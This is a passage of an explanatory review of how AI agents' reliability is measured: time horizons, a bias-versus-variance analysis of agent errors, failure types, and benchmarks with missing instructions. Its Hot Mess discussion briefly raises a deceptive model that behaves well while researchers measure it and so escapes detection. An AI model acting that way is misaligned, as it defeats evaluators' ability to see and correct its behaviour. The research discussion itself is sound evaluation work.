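Letting the models keep notes did not raise any model's partial credit on tasks over 30 minutes. Partial credit fell by 0.14 for Kimi K2.5, 0.13 for Mistral Small 3.2, 0.08 for Qwen3 30B and 0.06 for Mistral Nemo, and changed by 0.03 or less for the other six. Khanal and colleagues think writing notes used up steps and the notes took up space in the prompt. This scaffold added every note to every later prompt, so the result is evidence against that simple design but only weak evidence about systems that select which information to keep.

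They also recommend dividing long tasks into short ones, arguing that success would rise towards the short-task rate. But the whole task succeeds only if every piece does. If DeepSeek V3 had a 93% chance on each of four independent pieces, it would complete all four 75% of the time, below its 82% success rate on the longest tasks. Division may still help if someone checks and repairs the intermediate results.

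All ten models that Khanal and colleagues tested have open weights. Their pilot also showed that usage quotas can bias measurements of long tasks. Three models on free access ran out of their daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their apparent success by up to 15%.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

An agent can fail in the same way on every run or differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard tool from statistics, which divides error into a systematic part (bias) and a part that varies between runs (variance):

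error = bias² + variance

They define incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, with both summed over all questions or tasks.

For software, they ran agents 30 times on each of the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified and recorded which automatic tests passed. If a test passes with probability q, its error is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so for a single test it equals q, the pass rate. Across many tests that count equally toward the total error, it is the average pass rate weighted by each test's failure rate.

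| Agent | Average pass rate | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every test half of the time | 50% | 0.5 |
| Always passes half of the tests and never the others | 50% | 0 |
| Passes every test 99% of the time | 99% | 0.99 |

As the last row shows, an agent can be highly incoherent in this sense and still be excellent. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, objects that the everyday meaning of "incoherent" misleads readers, and adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the Hot Mess paper's authors agreed in the comments that the term had caused confusion, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

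Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on software tasks, multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, and questions about safety-related behaviour. In every setting, incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. More mistakes do not automatically mean more incoherence, because a mistake that a model makes every time counts as bias. A commenter on RobertM's post overlooked this distinction in calling the finding obvious because harder tasks cause more mistakes.

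Questions that lead to long reasoning are also harder. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs of each question or task at the median length. The longer runs were more incoherent than the shorter ones, although both halves had similar accuracy. The split removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that length causes the incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one, which would be a property of the questions and not of the models. A model may also reason longer on runs where it happens to be undecided.

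When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is also evidence against length as the cause, because if longer reasoning by itself made errors more erratic, a larger budget should have raised incoherence. In the software tasks, limits on messages and time may also contribute to incoherence. An agent that reached 250 messages or one hour got no credit for its repair, so a task near either limit could pass on some runs and fail on others solely because of the limit.

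**Difficulty and model size.** On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. Separately, Hägele and colleagues trained very small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that searches step by step for the minimum of a function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

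RobertM argues that the paper selectively emphasizes cases where larger models are more incoherent, since incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments. In another model family, Gemma 3, it fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The author who replied called the relation with size complex and the result on length extremely robust. Both descriptions seem fair, because incoherence correlates with length throughout and the effect of size depends on the test.

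### What each kind of error means for safety

Errors that vary between runs are hard to predict from a few tests, but a second attempt or a vote among several attempts often corrects them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world often can't use these remedies, because it can't undo actions such as issuing a refund or deleting a file.

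Repeated errors are easier to find in testing, but voting across several runs does not remove them, and thousands of copies of the agent would all make the same mistake. In the worst case, the agent consistently pursues a goal that its developers did not intend.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They still regard badly specified training goals as a serious danger, though their experiments did not include any, and they think their results make research on that problem relatively more important.

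These experiments are weak evidence about whether models will have dangerous goals. A model that always gets a chemistry question wrong has a high bias because it lacks knowledge, and we can't infer from that what it would pursue if it were more capable. RobertM makes this objection, and also argues that a deceptive model could behave well while researchers are measuring it. The author replies that such a model would count as biased, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true of its overall behaviour, but tests would detect the bias only if they included the situations where the model misbehaves. A low share of bias on ordinary tasks therefore does little to rule out rare, deliberate harm.

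The variable part may also need dividing further. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that it contains at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. For a developer, the amount of each kind matters more than the total.

### Which types of failure grow with length

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues looked for causes directly. They collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, of which 1,995 failed, and had a language model read each failed run and assign it a type. There are seven types:

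- **Environment:** the agent misses a change or an error in its surroundings, such as a refused command.
- **Instruction:** it misreads the request, or the request is unclear.
- **False assumption:** it treats a guess as a fact.
- **Planning error:** it chooses wrong steps or the wrong order.
- **Catastrophic forgetting:** it ignores an earlier constraint that is still in its prompt.
- **Memory limitation:** it loses information that no longer fits in the prompt.
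- **History error accumulation:** it builds on an earlier mistake.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks grow longer. Their published figures do not show this, because they break failures down by domain and model, not by length.

| Domain | Planning errors, as a share of failures | Other common types |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot arms | 94.9% | None |
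| Databases | 79.3% | False assumption 7.5% |
| Websites | 74.9% | Environment 11.3%, memory limitation 6.2% |
| Operating system | 36.7% | Instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limitation 15.1% |

The figure for robot arms partly reflects the set-up. The agent had to write out its whole plan before the arms moved, so almost any failure would look like a planning error. The models also differed. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2% of Sonnet 4's, while environment failures made up 32.5% of Sonnet 4's. (Some captions name two older models, but the numbers of runs match these two.)

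History error accumulation accounts for only 0.1% of operating-system failures and none elsewhere. This is surprising because wrong values often spread to later calls. Wang and colleagues say that a run can belong to several types at once, but their shares add up to 100%, so the judge seems to have given each run only one label. If an agent plans badly at the start and then builds on the result, the judge may label the run as a planning failure.

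To validate the labels, two experts independently classified the same 40 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's agreement with one human annotator on 40 runs was higher, at 0.84, which may mean that the model learned that person's way of separating the failure types. Forty runs are also too few to check the labels for the rarer of the seven types.

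Wang and colleagues could still answer the question from the existing labels if they counted them separately at each task length and reported each type of failure as a share of all runs as well as of all failures. Suppose that failures rise from 10% of runs on short tasks to 80% on long ones, and that planning errors cause 60% of the failures at both lengths. Planning errors would then cause 6% of runs to fail on short tasks and 48% on long ones.

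## Kinds of difficulty that length does not capture

Two tasks that each take a skilled person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. The jobs in this table are invented but realistic for an online shop.

| What differs | An hour's work that suits an agent | An hour's work that is harder for it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tool calls | Read a long supplier contract and summarise its return terms | Correct 60 product records, one at a time |
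| Feedback | Repair a program whose tests run in seconds | Rewrite a product page so that fewer buyers return the item, with results due in a month |
| Changing conditions | Reconcile last month's refunds | Allocate the last 30 bottles while orders keep arriving |
| Unstated requirements | Write a script that has to pass ten listed tests | Write a script that colleagues will maintain, following habits nobody has written down |
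| Judgment | Count the complaints that mention late delivery | Choose which three complaints the shop should deal with first |

The contract takes a person an hour because people read slowly, but an agent can read it in one call. With the product records, the agent has 60 chances to make a mistake. An agent repairing the program can keep trying until the tests pass, but one creating the new product page gets no feedback during the run on whether the page is any good. When the agent allocates the bottles, a stock figure it read a few minutes earlier may already be wrong. Colleagues may find the script unacceptable even if it works perfectly. Sensible people may disagree about which complaints matter most, so even the grading is uncertain.

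### Messiness scores in 2025

Kwa and colleagues suspected that their tasks were tidier than real work. They read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, and o1 did so in only 2. The most common failure for o1 was giving up too early, which happened in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two sets of failures are not directly comparable, because o1 solved more tasks and so failed on harder ones. Agents still seemed to struggle when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information without being told to.

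To test this impression, Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, which make up the longer part of METR's suite, on 16 "messiness" factors. These are properties that tend to make real work harder than a benchmark, such as limited resources, a novel situation or an environment that changes while the agent works. After allowing for task length, models did worse on messier tasks. But success improved over time at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks, and they found no sign that progress on the messier ones was levelling off.

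Messiness can shorten agents' time horizon without slowing its growth. Suppose their horizon on messy tasks is a quarter of their horizon on tidy ones, and both double every seven months. Performance on messy tasks then stays 14 months behind.

This first test was useful but limited. A program scored every task, so even the messiest had a result that could be checked automatically, and the suite left out the tasks that need the most judgment. The combined score can't show which of the 16 factors lowers performance, and the messy and tidy tasks may have differed in other ways. The models tested are now old, and the more informative results since then come from tasks chosen because they are hard to score.

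### Tasks that need judgment

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, though it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

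METR made more use of open-ended tasks over the following months. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Sunlight, a task in which the agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a test of conceptual reasoning. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used LMCA again, together with a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The speedrun, which has a clear measure of success, was also the main test METR (2026) used to conclude that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". That conclusion also relied on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed it off.

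The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues reports on both kinds of work. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. Newsroom America describes two judgment tasks in the update, both related to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The second task is probably LMCA, whose dataset consists of rated conceptual arguments.

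The same article reports clear progress on evaluation design, even though its result there sounds like complete failure. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can clear METR's bar without being one that its staff would use, in which case counting only the useful designs hides the improvement.

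It would also help to know how often people succeed at the design task. METR's researchers probably discard many of their own ideas for evaluations, and a skilled outsider with the same brief might produce nothing useful either. If the correct scores for the philosophical arguments come from human raters, a model can lose points by weighing arguments differently from those raters, even if its reasoning is no worse.

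These results are good evidence that success on long, checkable tasks doesn't guarantee success on work that needs judgment. They don't yet show how reliability falls as such work gets longer, which would require many tasks of different lengths and a dependable way to score them. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but according to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

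### Differences between domains

The kind of work affects both the time horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work.

Even within software, the measured growth in horizons depends on the choice of tasks and time estimates. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that horizons doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own suite, the horizons of models released in 2024 doubled every 143 days. One possible reason for the difference is that the times on SWE-bench Verified are estimates for maintainers who already know the code. If these estimates are too short mainly for the easier tasks, they understate the horizons of weaker models and so exaggerate the growth.

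In some domains, length hardly matters. Among the ten open models discussed earlier, average partial credit on software tasks halved from the shortest group to the longest, but on document tasks it barely changed. When success depends so little on length, a time horizon is a poor summary because a slight improvement can change it greatly. Suppose an agent completes 55% of ten-minute tasks and 45% of ten-hour tasks in some domain. With a logistic curve, its 50% horizon is about 77 minutes. If a new version's success rate is five percentage points higher at every length, its horizon rises to ten hours, about eight times as long.

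Progress may also be faster on some kinds of task than on others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately trained models for these areas, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check. It found no such acceleration on the WeirdML benchmark, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration.

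### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe agents doing work that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

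A second *Research acceleration* report, *The jagged frontier*, followed in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention.

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

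These rates are compatible with the September announcement, because an agent that can do some tasks lasting several days may still fail most tasks that take an afternoon. OpenAI cautions that the increase can't be attributed to capability alone, since researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers began to delegate harder work of the same length, and overstate it if they learned which jobs suit an agent.

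Agents' success seems to depend heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. The gap was 54 percentage points, compared with 11 points between the two length bands in October. This comparison is only suggestive, because the monitoring tasks may also have been shorter.

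Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components are becoming automated, but humans remain involved.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often take METR's plot to mean that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The writer Ramez Naam thinks OpenAI's and Google's own data refute such forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons inside the two companies with estimates based on benchmarks. The Google figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

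Naam estimated METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, because he did not have METR measurements for the benchmark side. The internal horizons and most of the lengths below follow from the ratios he reports.

| 80% horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| On internal work | about 12 minutes | about 9 minutes |
| Estimated from ECI for a matching model | 6.6 hours (33 times as long) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
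| In the *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast | 22 hours (111 times) | 17 hours (114 times) |
| Estimated from ECI for the best models on 1 September | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |

The last row looks much too high. Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% horizons of public models at up to 27 hours in November. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, as in Barry's best-predicting curve for Opus 4.6, it would be between five and six hours, and the ratio for OpenAI would fall from 133 to about 27. This is only a rough check, because the tasks in METR's update differ from those in the older suite, but it suggests that much of the largest gap comes from the extrapolation and not from agents' performance at work.

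The remaining gap is still large. To interpret it, one has to know whether both sides measured the same thing, and they did not.

| | METR's suite | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained tasks that METR selected | Work that researchers chose to give to agents |
| Success | The result reaches a set score | Estimated completion without human intervention |
| Time | Skilled outsiders' time, measured or estimated | Estimated human effort |

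METR's human times are for people who don't know the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, the same task will look much shorter in OpenAI's data. On METR's own code changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on these tasks than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes would take an outsider 1 to 3.6 hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. The ratios may not apply to OpenAI's work, much of which is not code repair, but the correction could be large enough to explain most of the gap.

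An agent on a METR task works alone from a self-contained description. A researcher at OpenAI may step in because the agent is failing, or because they have changed the plan or thought of something to add. If OpenAI's method counts every intervention against the agent, some of the failures it records would not count as failures on a benchmark.

A few tasks that no agent can finish alone can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours on ordinary tasks and a slope b of 0.8, which gives it an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. Now suppose that 15% of tasks at every length are impossible for it, perhaps because they need access it doesn't have. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon falls to 7.5 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls much less, to about two and a half hours. METR tries to remove broken tasks from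 its suite, but nobody does this for a researcher's daily work. Naam discusses the objection about impossible tasks in an addendum.

The choice of 80% also affects how fast internal horizons seem to grow. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A logistic curve through the two bands that EconoTimes reports, placing each band at its geometric midpoint, gives these rough values:

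| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly changes, in line with Naam's point, and is close to the 12 minutes his ratios imply. But the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is still rapid, though slower than the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report for METR's tasks. The calculation uses only two bands, and the 80% values lie far below the shorter one, so it mainly shows that progress can look fast or slow depending on the success rate chosen.

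None of this refutes Naam's main argument. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can score, so they tend to leave out the kinds of work that agents do worst. The messiness scores and METR's judgment tasks both support this. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. A manager who wants to know how much work an agent can finish unaided has good reason to prefer the internal figures, because it makes little difference to the manager whether the agent failed because it lacked ability or because the task was vague, impossible or dependent on a colleague.

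The objection to Naam's ratios is that they combine several causes. Agents' lack of ability, their lack of context and a difference in how people estimate time would each shorten the internal horizon, but better models would fix only some of these. The evidence supports the claim that METR's horizons overstate how long agents can work unaided on ordinary research tasks, but it doesn't justify dividing those horizons by 33 or 41 to correct them.

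OpenAI or Google could narrow the uncertainty with a fairly small study. They could time outside contractors on a random sample of internal tasks, and run one model on both those tasks and METR's. Recording why people intervened would show how many of the failures the agent caused.

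## Instructions with information missing

Some of the tasks that agents failed inside OpenAI may have been described too vaguely. In the online shop, a customer with two cards on file may ask for a refund without naming either. Researchers can remove such information just by editing the instruction, but it is harder to determine how much is missing.

### Ambiguous, incomplete or only brief

Pu and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, separate two kinds of unclear request. An ambiguous request has several valid readings, each leading to a different but complete answer. An underspecified request lacks information that the agent needs to succeed. A short request may be neither. For example, if a user writes "Refund my last order" and the records show one last order and one card, the agent has everything it needs.

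The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is ambiguous, missing a constraint, or only brief. Given "list the top customers", an agent could rank customers by revenue or by number of orders and produce a complete list either way, so the request looks ambiguous. Pu and colleagues use it as an example of a missing constraint, because the person who wrote it had one ranking in mind and didn't state it. If the agent can read a written rule that "top" means revenue, the request is only brief.

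"Send the report to the team" depends just as much on what the agent can find out.

| What the agent can find | Kind of request |
|---|---|
| One team with one mailing list | Brief |
| A sales team and a support team, each with a mailing list | Ambiguous |
| No record of any team or its addresses | Incomplete |

Most benchmarks accept only one outcome, so an agent that picks the wrong team fails just as it would if it had no address. Over repeated runs, however, an agent that guesses between two teams will be right about half the time, while one that has to invent an address will almost never be right.

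### Why missing information has no natural unit

Missing details don't add up the way minutes or steps do, because they differ in importance and in how easily an agent can recover them. An agent can often find a missing file name by listing the folder, but it can't look up which card a customer prefers. The count also depends on who does the counting, since one person might count a delivery address as one detail and another might count it as four.

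Removing a detail can make a task easier. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request to find all users aged 18 to 34. Without the age range, it becomes a valid request for all users, which an agent can fulfill by returning everyone.

*EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) tests agents on office tasks with missing, superfluous or contradictory information, and calculates the smallest number of facts that would determine the required result. This is a more careful count than the number of facts removed, and it can be lower because one answer may make another irrelevant. For example, if the customer wants an exchange, the agent doesn't need to know which card to refund. But a choice between two cards still counts the same as a choice among fifty orders.

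Researchers vary the wording of a detail or the number of details they remove. One task that Pu and colleagues edited asks for spreadsheet headers in sky blue and gives the exact colour code. They can delete the colour, so that the instruction only asks for a new background, or replace it with a vague phrase ("a specific shade of blue") or a generic one ("an appropriate color"). Deletion sometimes leaves odd wording that might alert a careful reader that something is missing. When they also deleted "horizontally centered" from this task, the instruction told the agent to make sure that all values "are in their cells".

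### How LHAW makes and sorts its variants

Pu and colleagues built their benchmark, LHAW, in four stages:

1. They select tasks that agents can already do with full instructions.
2. A language model divides each instruction into details and sorts them into goals (what to produce), constraints (rules and thresholds), inputs (which files or data to use) and context (background such as who "the team" is). It also rates, as 0, 0.5 or 1, how much a wrong value would damage the task and how easily an agent could guess the right one. A detail's priority is damage × (1 − guessability). The name of an output file scores 1, because a wrong name fails the task and nobody could guess it. An input file that the agent could find by looking in the folder scores 0.5.
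3. The model writes variants with one or two details removed. The final benchmark uses only deletion.
4. Agents attempt each variant several times, and the results determine its class.

| Class | What happened in the trial runs |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeded, but the runs ended in different states |
| Benign | Every run succeeded, with the same end state |
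| New task (discarded) | Every run failed in the same way, and a language model judged that the result satisfied the shortened instruction |

The released benchmark has 285 variants of tasks from three existing benchmarks.

| Source | Kind of work | Original tasks | Variants | Critical, divergent, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Using tools on many connected services | 100 | 100 | 50, 30, 20 |
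| TheAgentCompany | Office work in a simulated software company | 13 | 85 | 40, 30, 15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs to real software | 75 | 100 | 31, 34, 35 |

A good reason to begin with tasks that agents can do is that removing facts can hardly lower scores that are already low. On the harder of Xu and colleagues' two sets of tasks, eight of nine models scored below 18 out of 100 even with full instructions. Pu and colleagues couldn't apply the rule strictly to TheAgentCompany, where agents rarely finish a whole task, so they kept tasks on which agents completed at least half of the checkpoints on average.

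The researchers also chose the mix of classes, so the overall scores partly reflect that choice. On MCP-Atlas, the five models tested averaged 96% with full instructions and 44% on the variants. On SWE-Bench Pro, they averaged 91% and 73%. The smaller drop on SWE-Bench Pro is not good evidence that programmers can be vaguer than other users, because only 31% of its variants are critical, compared with 50% on MCP-Atlas. The selection doesn't always exaggerate the harm. Of the 233 candidate variants from TheAgentCompany, 63% were critical, a larger share than in the final set.

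### One detail or two

The table shows pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs, on MCP-Atlas when agents had nobody to ask.

| Model | Full instruction | One detail removed | Two details removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 38.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 35.5% |

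The three scores of 100% reflect the selection of tasks, which required only one success in three runs from each of these models. Some of those successes were probably lucky. A model with a 50% chance of success on each run fails three new runs in a row 12.5% of the time, so its score would have dropped somewhat even with the full instruction. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash weren't used to select the tasks, so their baselines are more trustworthy. Over all 100 variants, their scores fell by 48 and 49 points, to 39% and 44%, which is too much for luck in the selection to explain.

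The effect of removing a second detail is much less certain. Every MCP-Atlas variant comes from a different task, so the two right-hand columns compare 38 tasks with 62 others. For Opus 4.5, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 to 42 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, the difference is only 4 points, well within the margin of error. The figures show that missing details reduce success, but they don't reliably measure how much further it falls when a second detail is missing. A better test would remove one detail and then a second from the same task.

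Pass@3 also doesn't show how often an agent succeeds in a single run. With one detail removed, Opus 4.5 could have succeeded in as few as 20% of its runs, if each solved variant passed only once, or as many as 60.5%, if each passed all three times. Pass@3 particularly overstates reliability when an agent can guess. An agent that picks one of two cards at random in each run has an 88% chance of refunding the right one at least once in three runs.

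### Results by class

On MCP-Atlas, most of the harm came from the critical variants. In each cell, the left figure is pass@3 without questions, and the right figure is pass@3 when the agent could question a simulated user.

| Model | Critical (50 variants) | Divergent (30) | Benign (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% → 70% | 73% → 77% | 90% → 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% → 76% | 53% → 63% | 95% → 85% |
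| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% → 64% | 57% → 70% | 90% → 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8% → 52% | 77% → 87% | 95% → 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% → 52% | 67% → 67% | 100% → 95% |

Pu and colleagues treat the low scores on critical variants as confirmation that their method works. This reasoning is partly circular, because they called these variants critical after agents had failed every trial run. The scores do show that the failures carry over to other runs and models, a useful but weaker finding.

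On SWE-Bench Pro, the way variants were classified may have determined GPT-5.2's score in advance. Without questions, the model solved none of the 31 critical variants and all 69 of the others. This would be expected if the GPT-5.2 runs used to classify the variants also served as its test runs, in which case its overall score of 69% reflects only the chosen mix of variants. Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same critical variants without the missing details, so a detail that is critical for one agent can be unnecessary for another.

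The original tasks also differ in difficulty between the classes. In TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.5 with full instructions solved 54% of the original tasks for the critical variants and all of those for the benign variants, so some of the gap between the classes existed before any information was removed.

The type of missing detail also seems to matter. On MCP-Atlas, models solved 75% to 92% of variants that lacked context, but only 31% to 49% of those that lacked a goal, constraint or input. Only 12 variants lacked context, so this is weak evidence at best.

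### Vague wording and deleted details

Pu and colleagues also compared the three ways of obscuring a detail by applying each to the candidate variants from TheAgentCompany and testing Gemini 3 Flash. The agent solved 29.6% of the variants with deleted details, 27.5% of those with generic wording and 19.2% of those with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while a deleted detail may prompt them to notice the gap and ask. This explanation is plausible for agents that can ask, but it fits these trials less well, because the trials were used to class variants by how the agent did without the missing information. The comparison also rests on one agent and 13 original tasks.

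A much larger study suggests the opposite. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that measured the depth of terminal tasks, wrote six unclear versions of each of 48 tasks. In one task, the full instruction is to report the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version is to provide a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal only identifies the file. The researchers ran five models in four scaffolds, three times per version, for 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if it completed the original task and obeyed the original rules. With full instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded.

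| Unclear part | Success if ambiguous | Success if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraint | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Missing information did more harm than ambiguous wording in all three rows. This is better evidence than a test of one agent, but the grading affects the comparison. An agent that stopped to ask a question got no reply, so its run counted as incomplete even when asking was sensible. Huang and colleagues estimate that if agents had received full answers to their questions, they would have done slightly better with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one.

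The zero for missing constraints also makes the agents look worse than they were. They completed 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but every completed run broke a rule that the request no longer mentioned. In the online shop, this would be like deleting the refund policy and then marking the agent down for ignoring it. The result shows that agents don't reliably infer such rules, so a shop should write them down. It doesn't show which agents handle missing constraints better, since all of them scored zero.

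In the same study, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 24.8% of single runs on unclear tasks. Over three runs of each task, it succeeded at least once on 39.9% of tasks but all three times on only 11.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the best two of the five models with full instructions, but the worst two on average when instructions were unclear.

### When agents could ask

In a second set of runs, Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The simulated user was a language model that knew the full instruction and which details were missing. With this tool, two of the three selection models recovered more than half of the performance they had lost on MCP-Atlas, and the third, Gemini 3 Pro, recovered slightly less than half.

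| Model | Solved without questions | Solved with questions | Gain per question, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

Gain per question is the increase in pass@3 divided by the number of questions asked in all runs. Since there are 100 variants, a value of 0.15 means about seven questions for each additional variant solved. GPT-5.2 needed about fifteen. It asked questions in nearly every run and often put several in one message. A user might still prefer it to Gemini 3 Flash, which asked far less but solved fewer variants.

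The measure is unreliable when gains are small. Gemini 3 Pro has the study's highest value, 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, but its gain there was 4.8 points, or about four of the 85 variants.

When the agent could ask questions, removing a second detail no longer seemed to hurt its performance. Opus 4.5 solved 74% of variants with one detail removed and 81% of those with two removed. Pu and colleagues think the user could contribute more when more was missing. Two gaps may also be easier to notice than one. The two groups again contain different tasks, so the comparison is not exact.

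The comparison between runs with and without questions is the most reliable in the study, because the model, the tasks and the missing details stay the same. Chance explains little of the gain on MCP-Atlas, where models solved at most 14% of the critical variants without questions and at least 52% with them. GPT-5.2's gain of 22 points on SWE-Bench Pro is less certain. If its baseline there comes from the classification runs, it would probably have solved some of those variants on a second try without asking anything.

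Agents would probably gain less from the tool in ordinary use, because when Pu and colleagues provided it, they also told agents that the task might be missing critical information and that they should ask for it. The gain therefore combines the effect of the warning with the effect of the answers. Such wording made a large difference in an experiment with Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer, the model asked 266 questions and its average share of completed checkpoints rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive, the model asked fewer than half as many questions (124), and the share rose by 16.7 points, about two thirds as much.

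Agents also asked about the wrong things. A language model reviewed the runs in which agents asked questions and found this fault in 35% to 47% of them, depending on the agent.

### Newer models and more levels of detail

LHAW gives at most three points per model: no details missing, one or two. Xu and colleagues go up to four missing facts and include newer models. Each model made one attempt at each task, and agents could ask a simulated user. These are the pass rates on the easier set of tasks:

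| Facts missing | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 88% | 100% | 82% | 55% |
| 1 | 23 | 83% | 78% | 52% | 44% |
| 2 | 9 | 78% | 56% | 56% | 22% |
| 3 | 13 | 69% | 46% | 62% | 31% |
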